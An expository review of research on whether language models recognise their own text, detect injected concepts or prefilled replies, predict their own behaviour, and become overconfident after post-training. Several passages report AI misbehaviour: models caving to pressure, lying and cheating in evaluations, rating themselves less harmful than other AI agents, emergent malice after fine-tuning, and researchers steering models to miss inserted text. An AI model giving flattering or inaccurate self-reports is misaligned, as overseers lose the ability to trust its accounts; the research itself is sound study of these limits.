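G. and Lindsey repeated the test on the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 after each training stage to find which one produces the effect. The base model's entropy did not differ between its own text and other models' text. After SFT, entropy was lower on the model's own text in the Assistant's turn, but higher in the other two formats. After DPO, it was lower on the model's own text in all three formats, and reinforcement learning widened the gap, mostly outside the Assistant's turn.

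A learned habit tied to the model's position in the template would be enough to explain the result after SFT. The result after DPO is harder to explain that way, because the advantage remains when the text is in the user's turn or has no template around it.

Surprisingly, SFT and DPO are enough, though neither uses on-policy text. G. and Lindsey suspect that it matters how the examples were selected, or that training covered only the Assistant's turn. The model may also have become familiar with the style it was taught, and its own output may be the closest match to that style in the test. To test this, one could have the SFT version read new answers by the models that wrote its training examples. If its entropy fell as far on those as on its own answers, it would be responding to a style rather than to its own authorship.

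### How surprise lowers entropy

Part of the effect has a simple mechanism. The surprise of a token is S = −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token just before reading it. G. and Lindsey took a context in which the model's entropy was H, appended a single token, and measured the new entropy H′. They repeated this with tokens ranging from the most likely one to quite unlikely ones. The relative change followed a roughly straight line:

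ΔH/H ≈ a · (S − H)/H + β

Here ΔH is H′ − H, and (S − H)/H is how far the token's surprisal S exceeded its expected value H, as a fraction of H. The constant a is the model's sensitivity to this excess, and β is the relative change in entropy when S equals H.

When a model samples its own text, the average surprise of a token equals the entropy, so the excess averages zero. Text by another author usually contains more tokens to which the model gave low probability, which raises entropy. The sensitivity a was similar in the base and post-trained models, with or without a chat template. But β was near zero for web text in both models and strongly negative in chats. If β were −0.3, for example, an entropy of 0.50 nats would fall to 0.35 after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected. In a chat, entropy therefore keeps falling while tokens are as surprising as expected, and a more surprising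 one can raise it again.

The researchers also steered Llama along its internal representation of surprise. Steering towards high surprise raised the entropy of its output, and steering towards low surprise reduced it. Recognising its own text through this mechanism doesn't require the model to represent an author, because it only has to detect that the words were expected.

Surprise may not be the whole explanation. When the researchers kept the chat format but replaced Llama's replies with those of a much smaller Qwen model, Llama represented entropy and surprise along almost entirely different directions. This suggests a broader difference in how Llama processes its own text and text it didn't write, although the smaller model's replies probably also differ in quality.

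### Detecting inserted text

Post-trained models also seem to settle on a topic before they start to answer. When asked to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, Llama chose from a much narrower range over 50 attempts than its base model did. The researchers then prefilled the start of the reply with "Haggis is". Llama's entropy over the rest of the reply was higher than when the same words followed a request to describe haggis. The same happened with all eight subjects they tried, while the base model showed the reverse. The prefilled words came from Llama's own answer to the haggis request, so the rise was due to a mismatch with what Llama was about to say rather than an unfamiliar style.

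G. and Lindsey then told Llama there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of its answer, and asked it to answer a question and judge explicitly whether this had happened. They swapped the internal states that Llama had stored while reading a vague prompt with those from a specific one. In some runs, Llama had freely chosen a food, and they gave it the stored states from the haggis prompt. Llama then wrongly reported that text had been inserted. They could induce this error in all eight subjects.

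The researchers could also make Llama miss text that had been inserted. In five subjects, it initially gave a probability between 0.56 and 0.99 that its answer had been prefilled. After they swapped in stored states that matched the inserted text, the probability fell below 0.01 in four subjects and to 0.16 in the fifth. Llama seems to compare what it had been about to say with what the reply contains. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that models check their earlier intentions against the text produced.

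The swap worked even after the answer was complete, so Llama apparently makes this comparison only when it is about to give a verdict. To test whether surprise was involved, the researchers split the effect of the swap into two parts. The part along the directions for entropy and surprise did not change the verdict, while the rest reproduced the full effect. Llama therefore detects inserted text through a different mechanism from the one that lowers its entropy.

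Newer models show a similar separation in their behaviour. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used trivial choices on which a model had a stable preference, such as indie games or blockbusters, and inserted text arguing for the other option. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were placed, and never disowned unaltered text. It often returned to its usual preference without reporting anything wrong. Across models, the ability to detect an insertion was almost unrelated to the tendency to resist it (r = 0.08).

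Detecting inserted text and resisting it also depend on different cues. Rewriting inserted reasoning in another model's style made Claude models much more likely to detect it but had little consistent effect on whether they resisted it. Resistance depended mainly on whether the text contradicted the model's preference. Some detection relied on superficial cues, as in one set of transcripts where Claude cited hidden formatting tags, accidentally left in by the testing software, as a sign that the text was foreign. When Wang and colleagues asked models only to continue an altered conversation, the models almost never mentioned the alteration.

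### The Assistant as a point of comparison

A model can also judge whether it wrote a text when it sees that text outside the original conversation. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) showed the same Llama model one-sentence summaries of news articles and asked whether it had written them. As the Assistant, it gave a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88 for its own summaries and near zero for summaries by humans.

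Llama claimed to have written its base model's summaries about as confidently as it claimed its own. The base model has never been trained as the Assistant, so Llama may be judging whether it could have written a sentence rather than whether it did. But predictability alone isn't enough for Llama to claim a text. It denied having written famous passages such as the Declaration of Independence, even though its entropy on them was very low.

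G. then had the model write summaries as 22 personas, including a librarian, a pirate and a dragon. The model judged every summary as each persona and as the plain Assistant. On average, personas claimed the summaries they had written as their own with probability 0.78. The Assistant claimed the librarian's summaries with probability 0.89 and the pirate's with probability 0.05.

Three quantities moved together when the Assistant was the judge. One was how often it claimed a persona's text. Another was the distance between that persona and the Assistant in the model's internal space. The third was an entropy gap,

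ΔHₚ = H_Asst(textₚ) − Hₚ(textₚ)

which is the model's entropy when it reads persona p's text as the Assistant, minus its entropy when it reads the same text as p. The Assistant claimed less text from personas that were further away (r = −0.88) or had a larger entropy gap (r = −0.81), and distance and entropy gap rose together (r = +0.66).

One might expect other personas to work the same way, with a pirate disowning whatever the real author finds easier to predict. This failed for the most distinctive personas, whose judgements were also lopsided. The pirate claimed the dragon's summaries with a probability of 0.97, but the dragon claimed the pirate's with only 0.30. A different quantity predicted these judgements better:

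ΔH_A = H_Asst(text) − Hₑ(text)

where e is the persona doing the judging. The pirate tends to claim a text when it reads that text at lower entropy than the Assistant does, whoever wrote it. G. tried 22 other personas in place of the Assistant in this formula. For seven of the eight most distinctive judges, the Assistant was among the three best points of comparison, and no other persona did as well overall. It did poorly for judges that resemble it, such as the professor. That may be partly because two similar personas have similar entropies, which leaves little difference to measure.

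G. suggests that the model runs a rough statistical test between two possible authors, the pirate described in the system prompt and the Assistant, which is the model's default persona. Nothing in the prompt describes a dragon, so the model compares only these two and picks the better fit. This would explain why the pirate claims the dragon's summaries as its own, since they presumably sound more like a pirate than like the Assistant. The evidence is correlational and comes from one model. The pattern predicted the judgements of a persona left out of the analysis only moderately well (r = 0.47).

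A steering experiment gives some causal evidence that entropy-related states affect explicit claims of authorship, even though they had no effect on the verdict about inserted text. Steering Llama towards low entropy made it claim to have written almost every summary, including the human ones, while steering it towards high entropy made it deny writing almost all of them. The effect came mainly from the tokens before the summary. Steering only the summary, in either direction, made Llama stop claiming its own work. A control question unrelated to authorship would help to show whether steering had simply made the model more assertive.

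### Why explicit tests disagree

Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, found much weaker recognition in a smaller Llama model with 8 billion weights. They showed the model one text at a time and asked whether it had written it. The model gave "yes" a higher probability for its own text than for a human's in 52% to 66% of cases, depending on the type of text, where chance is 50%. The base model performed at chance.

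The model did better when it saw two texts side by side, and at first it could also tell its own writing from that of other AI models. But its texts were often longer, and once the researchers cut all texts to the same length, it could barely tell its own from other models' texts, though it could still tell its own from human texts. The base model also used length as a clue, but it wrongly treated longer texts as someone else's, although its own were longer. The post-trained model may therefore have learned that its own writing tends to be long.

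Perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is on average, would usually have been a better guide to authorship than the model's own answers. But it had almost no relationship to those answers, with correlations of at most 0.16. Ackerman and Panickssery instead found a direction in the model's internal states that controls whether it identifies a text as its own. They built it by contrasting texts the model had correctly identified as its own with texts it had correctly identified as not its own, and removed components linked to answer words such as "yes" and "I".

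Steering along this "self" vector in the middle layers could make the model claim or deny writing every text in a test set. In one open-ended test, the model said it had written a news article about election lawsuits. Removing the vector's direction lowered the probability that the model would claim a text from about 50% to under 30%, without changing its answers on unrelated tasks. Adding the vector only to the text the model was reading could also change its judgement. The texts that activated the vector most were cheerful and conversational, while unpleasant or highly technical texts had activations in the opposite direction. The model seems to associate its own writing with the kind that post-training encourages.

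In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) reached a more negative conclusion. Ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, each wrote 100 short texts and 100 long ones, then judged the whole collection. When the models had to pick a text's author from all ten, they were right just over 10% of the time, which is about chance. For the longer texts, they named a GPT or Claude model 97.7% of the time, although those families had written only 40% of the texts. In their written reasoning, the models often linked good prose with these well-known names, and GPT-5 sometimes dismissed "gpt-5" as a made-up model.

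When asked whether they had written a text, the models tested by Bai and colleagues were right 82% of the time on average for short texts and 72% for long ones. Only a tenth of the texts were the model's own, so a model that always said "no" would have scored 90%, and a model with some ability to recognise its own text could score less. For example, a model that says "yes" to 40% of its own texts and 20% of the others can partly tell them apart, but its accuracy is only 76%. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to the two groups, is 60%, where chance is 50%. The results therefore rule out strong recognition but not a weak ability hidden by a tendency to answer "no".

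*Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) tested how far the format explains these disagreements. The study varied the kind of text, whether models saw one text or two, and whether the text appeared in the user's turn or the Assistant's. Models generally did better when they saw two texts, and when the texts appeared in the user's turn. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) also found that models struggle more with a single text.

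Much of the variation came from models claiming whichever text seemed better as their own. They did well against weaker models and often fell below chance against stronger ones. Their choices were also closely related to the ones they made when St. Amand and colleagues asked which of two texts was better. But quality didn't explain everything. The researchers estimated that 21 of 23 models would still beat chance against an equally strong rival, as measured by human ratings, when shown pairs of texts in the user's turn. With single texts in the Assistant's turn, the estimates were all close to chance.

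Models show even less sign of recognising their own computer code. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Barkhordar and Thapa showed five models one program at a time and asked whether they had written it. Balanced accuracy was between 49% and 58%, where chance is 50%. When shown pairs of programs, the models tended to choose the longer one as their own. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose correctly 84% of the time when the other program was by DeepSeek-V3, which writes shorter code, but only 32% of the time when it was by GPT-5, which writes longer code. After the researchers removed comments and standardised variable names, most results fell to chance. A classifier trained to identify the author was still right about most of these programs, so the code still contained evidence that the models didn't use.

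These findings help explain the conflict. G. compared Llama's summaries with human writing and with deliberately colourful personas, both of which differ sharply from the Assistant's style. Bai and colleagues asked models to tell apart ten AI assistants with similar styles, and the list of names brought in the models' beliefs about which companies make good models. The entropy experiments also compared similar assistants, but they didn't require a model to say who wrote a text based on a small difference in its predictions.

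### The Assistant's turn and the Assistant's words

In many of these tests, a model could be recognising either the words or their position in the conversation. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, isolated the effect of position. They wrote neutral descriptions and put each one in the Assistant's turn, the user's turn or a system message. In 13 of 25 post-trained models, the internal states for the Assistant's version differed from those for the other two. Seven of these 13 also tended to say that they had written the message when it was in the Assistant's turn. None of the other 12 models did so. If the two traits were unrelated, the probability of this pattern would be 0.004.

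The researchers then edited the mark in six of the models. When they changed the mark on a message in the Assistant's turn to that of a user's message, the models almost stopped claiming the message as their own. The reverse edit made the models claim the user's messages more often, though only slightly in some of them. Editing the mark also affected answers in a guessing game where the model had to work out its role from who had sent an earlier message. It did not affect answers to questions about the message's content.

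All 25 models had been trained with a chat template, so a template alone doesn't guarantee such a mark. Formatting still matters a great deal for some of them. For one Qwen model, the template adds an empty reasoning block to the Assistant's messages. When this model answered without reasoning first, the probability that it claimed a message as its own was 0.79 with the block and 0.10 without it.

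Since the models hadn't written any of these messages, Li and colleagues show that a model can treat text as its own purely because of where it appears. This may also help explain why St. Amand and colleagues found weaker recognition in the Assistant's turn, where the template labels every candidate text as the model's own, including text written by other models.

### Familiarity or a self-model

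Familiarity alone may explain the drop in entropy, since a model's own phrasing is more predictable to it. It doesn't fully explain explicit claims of authorship, because Llama denied writing famous passages that were highly predictable to it, and perplexity barely predicted the smaller Llama's answers.

That extra ingredient could be ordinary knowledge of how authors write. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests for language models, describes self-recognition as "amnesic authorship attribution", since a model has no memory of writing a text and must rely on patterns in it. G. found that Llama could also identify famous human authors from a few snippets, and that it seemed to use some of the same internal machinery for this as for recognising itself. Llama may know the Assistant's prose much as it knows Shakespeare's, except that post-training has taught it to call the Assistant "me".

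There is some evidence that this link depends on the model's character. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that the kind of fine-tuning that makes models broadly malicious also reduced self-recognition to near chance in almost every case. Training the models to recognise their own text then made them less malicious, but so did training them on general-knowledge questions. The benefit may therefore have little to do with a self-model.

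Ackerman and Panickssery's vector comes closest to a self-model. It responds more to the model's own text than to human text, and changing it changes what the model says about authorship. It may still represent AI writing in general, because they built it by comparing the model's texts with human ones. Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) face the same problem in *LLM Self-Recognition*. Their probes separated models' summaries from human ones almost perfectly, even without the original prompt, when perplexity was a poor guide to authorship. But they did not test the probes on summaries by other models. A stronger test would compare the model's texts with texts of equal length and quality by another AI assistant. It would also check whether steering along the vector changes how sure the model is that an answer is correct, as well as whether it claims to have written that answer.

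## What a model can report about itself

Recognising one's own text requires only a judgement about the text. Chatbots also describe their thoughts and predict how they would behave, which would require knowledge of their internal states or habits. A fluent answer is little evidence of such knowledge, and even a true answer may not come from introspection. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer-based language model because it learned to say so in training.

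Lindsey sets four conditions for introspection. The report must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. The influence must also be internal, which excludes a model that infers its state by reading its own strange output. Finally, the model must represent something about the state, such as that a thought is out of place, and not merely express it. If researchers push a model towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about, it may answer "love" only because the push made that word more likely. Lindsey has only indirect evidence that models meet this last condition.

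### Injecting a concept

Concept injection lets researchers check a model's report about its internal state, because they choose that state themselves. Lindsey made steering vectors for 50 words by comparing Claude's internal state just before it answered a request such as "Tell me about bread" with its average state for other words. In the prompt, Lindsey told Claude that a researcher could inject "thoughts" and would do so in half the trials, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Lindsey steered Claude with one of the vectors while it read the question and wrote its reply.

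Another language model judged the replies. A reply counted as a success if it was coherent and reported an injected thought before naming the right concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was roughly two-thirds of the way through the network. The production versions of Claude gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

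Most injections therefore went unreported, and sometimes the injected concept appeared in the same reply that denied detecting it. With "ocean" injected, one reply was "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed". Stronger injections made the concept take over the reply.

An injected vector might just make the model more likely to answer "yes". Lindsey checked this by injecting the same concepts before unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and found no increase in "yes" answers. Random vectors had to be much stronger to have any effect, and even then the model detected only 9 in 100. The explanation in the prompt also mattered. When Lindsey left it out and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injected concept.

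Base models often reported injections that had not happened, and none of them identified real injections more often than it raised false alarms.

### Noticing without knowing what

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two of the largest open models, Qwen3 (235 billion weights) and Llama 3.1 (405 billion). Neither model gave a false alarm in the control trials. At the best layer for detection, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent replies, but it named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time at any layer. Of its wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". Its other wrong guesses tended to be concrete, pleasant words, whichever concept the researchers had injected.

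Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects that something is unusual but not what it is. It names the right concept only when the injected vector pushes its reply toward that concept, which is the usual effect of steering. Some reported detections may also come from a tendency to agree with odd suggestions. At one of the settings where the main effect was clearest, Qwen reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of trials and agreed that a politician was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16%. It reported injected thoughts more often than either, so this tendency doesn't explain all the detections.

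Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that even the remaining effect may not be introspection. In Lindsey's design, every trial with an altered internal state is also unusual, so a model could succeed by detecting any irregularity. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt instead said that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B detected real injections with few false alarms, but they often labelled these prompts as injections too. When the researchers offered "manipulated text" as a separate answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly chose "no intervention".

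They point out that a simple program could pass Lindsey's test by printing "my activations were altered" whenever its activations grew too large. The report would be accurate and have an internal cause, but the program would not represent its own states. Language models are more selective than this. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten positions in a text and asked three models which position it was. Averaged over several answer formats, the models were right between 44% and 66% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. With random vectors of the same size, they scored below chance. The researchers had selected concepts that worked well, so the scores overstate typical performance, but the models clearly aren't detecting size alone.

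### The circuit behind the answer

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced detection through Gemma 3 (27 billion weights) using 500 concepts. They broke the model's activity into features, much as Danilov and colleagues did for personas, and found two groups of features that matter for detection.

The first group, called gates, promotes the answer "No". Gates are most active when nothing has disturbed the model, and a strong injection in either direction along a concept's vector makes them less active. The second group, the evidence carriers, has hundreds of thousands of members, mostly in the layers just after the injection. Each becomes more active as the model's state moves in a direction it is sensitive to. Some respond to particular subjects, such as geology when the concept is granite, and others to interjections and abrupt changes of topic.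 An injected concept activates many carriers, which together suppress the gates, so the model stops giving its default "No".

Macar and colleagues tested each link by intervening:

- During injected trials, they reset the leading gates to the activity these have without an injection. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.
- In trials without an injection, they copied in the gates' activity from injected trials. The model then reported injections that had not happened, in up to 25.1% of cases.
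- Resetting the carriers roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate.

When the researchers began the model's reply by saying it had detected a concept, resetting the gates had less effect on its ability to name that concept. The naming rate fell from 57.7% to 46.2%, which supports Lederman and Mahowald's view that noticing and naming are largely separate.

Zou and colleagues found a similar division among the attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. One small group influences whether the model reports any change, and one or two heads in a later layer help select which position it reports. When they restored the first group to its undisturbed state, the models mostly stopped reporting a position, even when the later heads still carried the information.

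The circuit seems to come from post-training. The base version of Gemma reported an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not one had occurred, and its main gate responded much more weakly to injections. Macar and colleagues also tested the public versions of Olmo 3.1 (32 billion parameters), a successor to the model in which G. and Lindsey studied entropy. The detection rate was 11.5 percentage points below the false-alarm rate after SFT and 9.8 points above it after DPO.

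To find out which part of DPO made the difference, the researchers briefly trained the SFT version further on 5,000 pairs of answers. DPO on these pairs produced an advantage of 14.4 points. Training on only the better answer from each pair gave −13.5 points, and swapping the better and worse answers gave −21.8. The contrast between answers therefore matters more than the good examples. The model still gained the ability when any one domain was left out, so the pairs didn't need to cover any particular subject.

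In G. and Lindsey's experiments, DPO was also the stage after which Olmo had lower entropy on its own text, even outside the Assistant's turn. Learning to prefer one answer over another may teach a model to check whether something fits its context, which would help with both tasks. The injection results may have a simpler explanation. Much of the improvement consists of fewer false alarms, so DPO may mainly have taught the model to answer "No" firmly unless a disturbance changes its answer.

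Gemma detected injections best in the normal chat format. With the roles reversed or removed, it detected fewer but still gave no false alarms. When the prompt presented the exchange as a story, or as a dialogue between characters called Alice and Bob, it reported injections that hadn't happened. The circuit therefore works best when the model speaks as the Assistant, but it doesn't depend entirely on that role.

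### A denial that hides a signal

Post-training also seems to suppress the ability it creates. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and one activation direction largely controls refusal. When Macar and colleagues removed this direction from Gemma, detection at a fairly weak injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Models may learn to deny having thoughts much as they learn to refuse. Adding a single trained vector to the model at all times raised detection by about 75 percentage points on concepts the vector was not trained on, without causing false alarms.

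A change of prompt can have a similar effect. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concept vectors into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, but only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation. They fixed the model's reply in advance and removed the vector before asking about it. The model therefore could not infer the injection from odd output or react to a continuing disturbance, and had to rely on the internal states stored from the earlier text.

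At first, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. The researchers then added a document that explained how a language model can use its earlier internal states and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability rose to 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% without one. Filler text of the same length barely changed the probability for this question.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found the signal in layers before the final output with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the state at an earlier layer. "Yes" emerged around layer 48 of 64, peaked near layer 60, and weakened sharply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald saw the same pattern in their larger models. When these models denied an injection, the odds of "yes" in the middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in trials without an injection.

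But the document reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.3 (70 billion) from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected by chance. A correct "yes" also doesn't show that a model can identify what was done to it. The document raised Qwen's accuracy to 84% when the researchers falsely said that they had fine-tuned its weights, compared with 70% when they described the injection truthfully. Injections also shifted Qwen's answers to confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points.

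When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected one of nine concepts into a model, they could often identify it from the model's choice on a numbered list. In one condition, the model picked "programming" almost every time but never picked "cats" or "bread". The results show that information about the concept persists, though the researchers accept that persistence isn't recognition. They don't claim that the model monitors its own states in the stronger sense that Singh and colleagues require.

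### Predicting one's own behaviour

*Looking Inward* (2024), an early study by Binder, Chua and colleagues, tested whether a model can report its habits, as distinct from its momentary states. They fine-tuned one model to predict its own responses to hypothetical prompts and trained a second model on the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted the first model's responses better than the second model did, which they took as evidence of privileged access, meaning information that an outside observer lacks. The ability didn't extend to long outputs such as stories, or to related tasks such as coordinating with copies of itself. Singh and colleagues add that a model could make such predictions by computing what it would say, as it does for any prompt, without representing its own habits.

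Macar and colleagues also review 2025 work by Betley and colleagues, who trained models on a habit without ever describing it. A model trained to write insecure code could afterwards state that its code was insecure. In related experiments, models trained to make risky choices described themselves as risk-seeking. These reports are accurate and result from the training, but the models may not have produced them by examining their own habits. The training could have separately made both risky choices and the word "risk-seeking" more likely. Macar and colleagues discuss this general problem as "causal bypassing".

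A model may also predict itself well because it resembles itself more than any other model does. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) compared 21 open models' stated judgements about language with the probabilities the same models assigned to the text. According to Lindsey's summary, the models predicted themselves no better than this similarity would explain.

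Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested self-knowledge on behaviour that matters more in practice. They ran nine evaluations, including tests of lying, cheating and giving in to pressure, on 12 models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately. One test measured, for each academic subject, how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. The model then predicted these rates. The researchers scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates, where 1 means the patterns match perfectly and 0 means there is no relationship.

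| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, given the same description | 0.16 |
| The model on itself, shown its measured behaviour in other situations | 0.19 |
| The model on itself, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, shown the exact test questions | 0.28 |
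| Other models on themselves, shown the exact test questions | 0.35 |
| Average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

The last predictor never consults the model in question, yet it does far better than anything the model says about itself. That alone doesn't show a lack of self-knowledge, because models often behave alike and an average captures what they share. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of each behaviour was specific to a model:

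specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the other models, and c is the highest correlation possible given the measurement noise. If r were 0.6 and c were 0.9, about 56% of the measurable variation would be specific to the model. The actual share ranged from about 4% for accuracy on exam questions to about 97% for tests of whether an agent keeps to a policy.

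Self-knowledge should help most in the policy tests. In both versions, models shown the test material predicted themselves better than they predicted AI agents in general, with correlations of 0.11 and 0.22 compared with −0.09 and 0.02. But other models' predictions about themselves matched a model's behaviour about as well as its own predictions did, or better, with correlations of 0.24 and 0.21. Across all nine evaluations, a model's answers matched its own behaviour only 0.02 better than they matched other models' behaviour. The frontier models, which included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, showed no clear improvement, although a small one is possible.

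Models gave consistently more favourable answers when asked about "you". They predicted less harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general, by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they predicted better exam results. This could reflect a flattering self-model, or equally a habit from post-training, which rewards an assistant for saying it would not do harmful things.

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reached a more positive conclusion. Models had to predict, without reasoning first, things like the fifth word of their own reply or which side they would take in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). These tasks concern a single prompt, so a model can partly work out its response while processing that prompt, but it can't do the same for a habit that shows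 up across hundreds of conversations.

Their explanation of the dilemma results is also uncertain. Models spread their attention more widely over the text when asked to predict their eventual choice than when asked to choose. The better predictions may therefore come from considering the dilemma more carefully rather than from self-knowledge.

### Training a model to predict itself

If models don't know their own habits, developers could try to teach models about them. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, built a benchmark for this from questions whose answers they could check against the model's behaviour. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 623 to a mathematics problem. After the researchers inserted a misleading fact, both usually answered 622, but when asked whether the change would affect their answer, both said no.

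Zeng and colleagues score a model's predictions by how much they improve on a simple rule that ignores the particular question. If a model's answers rarely change, always predicting "no change" is usually right but scores zero. RL on questions about the models' own behaviour improved the overall score in all three model families they trained. However, a trained Qwen model predicted Llama's behaviour better than a trained Llama did. Another pairing showed an advantage for self-prediction, so the results are mixed. General ability seems to matter at least as much as whether a model is predicting itself.

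Such training has a further difficulty, because the model's predictions and its behaviour come from the same weights. Let b(θ) be how often a model with weights θ does something, and s(θ) how often it says it does. Developers measure b(θ₀) and train the model until its statement matches:

s(θ₁) ≈ b(θ₀)

But the trained model is accurate only if s(θ₁) ≈ b(θ₁). Suppose a model gives in to pressure 40% of the time and is trained to say so, but the training also lowers the rate to 25%. Its answer of 40% describes the model before training. Retraining it to say 25% may change the rate again. Developers need the stated and actual rates to agree after training, and one round of training doesn't guarantee that.

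Blandfort and Pawar found this problem when they fine-tuned four models on records of each model's own behaviour. The models learned to predict the kind of behaviour they had trained on, but the behaviour itself changed, and the skill did not transfer broadly to other tests. Zeng and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant benefit from updating the correct answers during training. Their training made relatively small changes to the weights, and most of their questions concerned individual prompts. The behaviour being predicted may change much less under those conditions.

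### Self-description as evidence

A model's description of its own habits is weak evidence that it has a self-model, because the model could give much the same description from general knowledge of AI assistants. If the model reports nothing, that is also only weak evidence that it lacks one. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers injected a state associated with pain into a model. The state changed the model's behaviour, a probe could read it where the answer was forming, and the model could learn to name it without error. But only one of the ways of asking led the model to report the state more often than in matched controls, and the difference was 2.2 percentage points. A self-model could likewise affect a model's confidence without showing up in what the model says about itself.

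Concept injection provides better evidence because the researchers control the state and can check whether the model reports it. It shows that post-trained models can detect some disturbances in their own processing. But a self-model would also have to represent the disturbed state as the model's own, and Lindsey leaves open whether models link such states to the Assistant in particular. In a control relevant to this question, Lederman and Mahowald injected a concept into Qwen but asked it whether a different model had received an injection. At many of the injection layers they tested, Qwen answered yes about as often as when asked about itself.

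## Overconfidence after post-training

The most direct evidence that a self-model might affect confidence comes from Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who found an ownership bias when they moved an answer between the Assistant's turn and the user's. They also found that post-trained models were much less calibrated than base models even when the prompt had no turns, so much of the loss of calibration may have a simpler explanation than a self-model.

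### Calibration before and after post-training

Base models tend to be well calibrated because pretraining penalises them for being too sure. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a short argument for this. Take all the texts to which a model gives more than some threshold probability. Let δ be the difference between the total probability the model gives these texts and how often they really occur. If the total is too high, multiplying all these probabilities by a factor s slightly below 1 would improve the model's predictions. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the pretraining loss L as s changes:

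δ = |dL/ds| at s = 1

The slope of the loss is zero at a minimum, so the mismatch disappears there. The argument covers only one threshold, but results from real models are consistent with it. The base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but the version after RL was less well calibrated.

Post-training is needed to explain why models are overconfident, but not why they make mistakes, since even a well-calibrated model can be wrong. For example, a base model that never learned someone's birthday can be calibrated by spreading its probability over many dates, but the date it produces will usually be wrong.

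Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the change in six open models, a smaller and a larger version each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. They used MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions from 57 subjects, and took the probability of each option's letter as the model's confidence in that option. They ran the post-trained models both with the chat template and with the plain prompt they gave the base models, which separates the effect of training from that of the format. The averages over the six models were:

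| Version | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1% | 0.062 |
| Post-trained, without the template | 71.8% | 0.193 |
| Post-trained, with the template | 72.9% | 0.220 |

Post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 points and ECE by 13.1 points, and the template added another 2.7 points of ECE. Without the template, ECE rose by only 2 points in the larger Llama but by 32 points in the smaller Gemma, so the size of the effect depends heavily on how a developer trains the model.

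The four probabilities for a question add up to at most 100%, so on this measure a model can't be too confident in all four options at once. The higher ECE means the probabilities have become too extreme. For example, a post-trained model might give its top option 95% where the base model gave it 60%, without being right that much more often.

The researchers then asked models for their confidence as the probability of "true", a percentage or a phrase. Post-trained models again did worse than base models, and 70% to 92% of the gap was present without the template. But base models also did badly when they had to state their confidence. Their average ECE was 0.10 for the probability of "true", 0.39 for percentages and 0.34 for phrases. The claim that base models are well calibrated therefore applies mainly to their probabilities, and much less to the confidence they state.

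### Confident factual errors

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with their post-trained versions. The models answered 22,267 factual questions in their own words, unlike in multiple-choice tests, where the right answer is always among the options. The researchers defined confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, and a confident error as a wrong answer with a confidence of at least 0.95.

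The base models made between 38 and 104 confident errors each, and the post-trained versions made between 560 and 2,061. This 10- to 35-fold increase starts from very small numbers. Post-trained models also gave many more confident answers that were right, so the share of confident answers that were wrong is a more useful measure. It rose from 3–4% in the base models to 11–26% in the post-trained ones. When the base models were at least 95% confident, they were right at least 95% of the time, but this no longer held after post-training.

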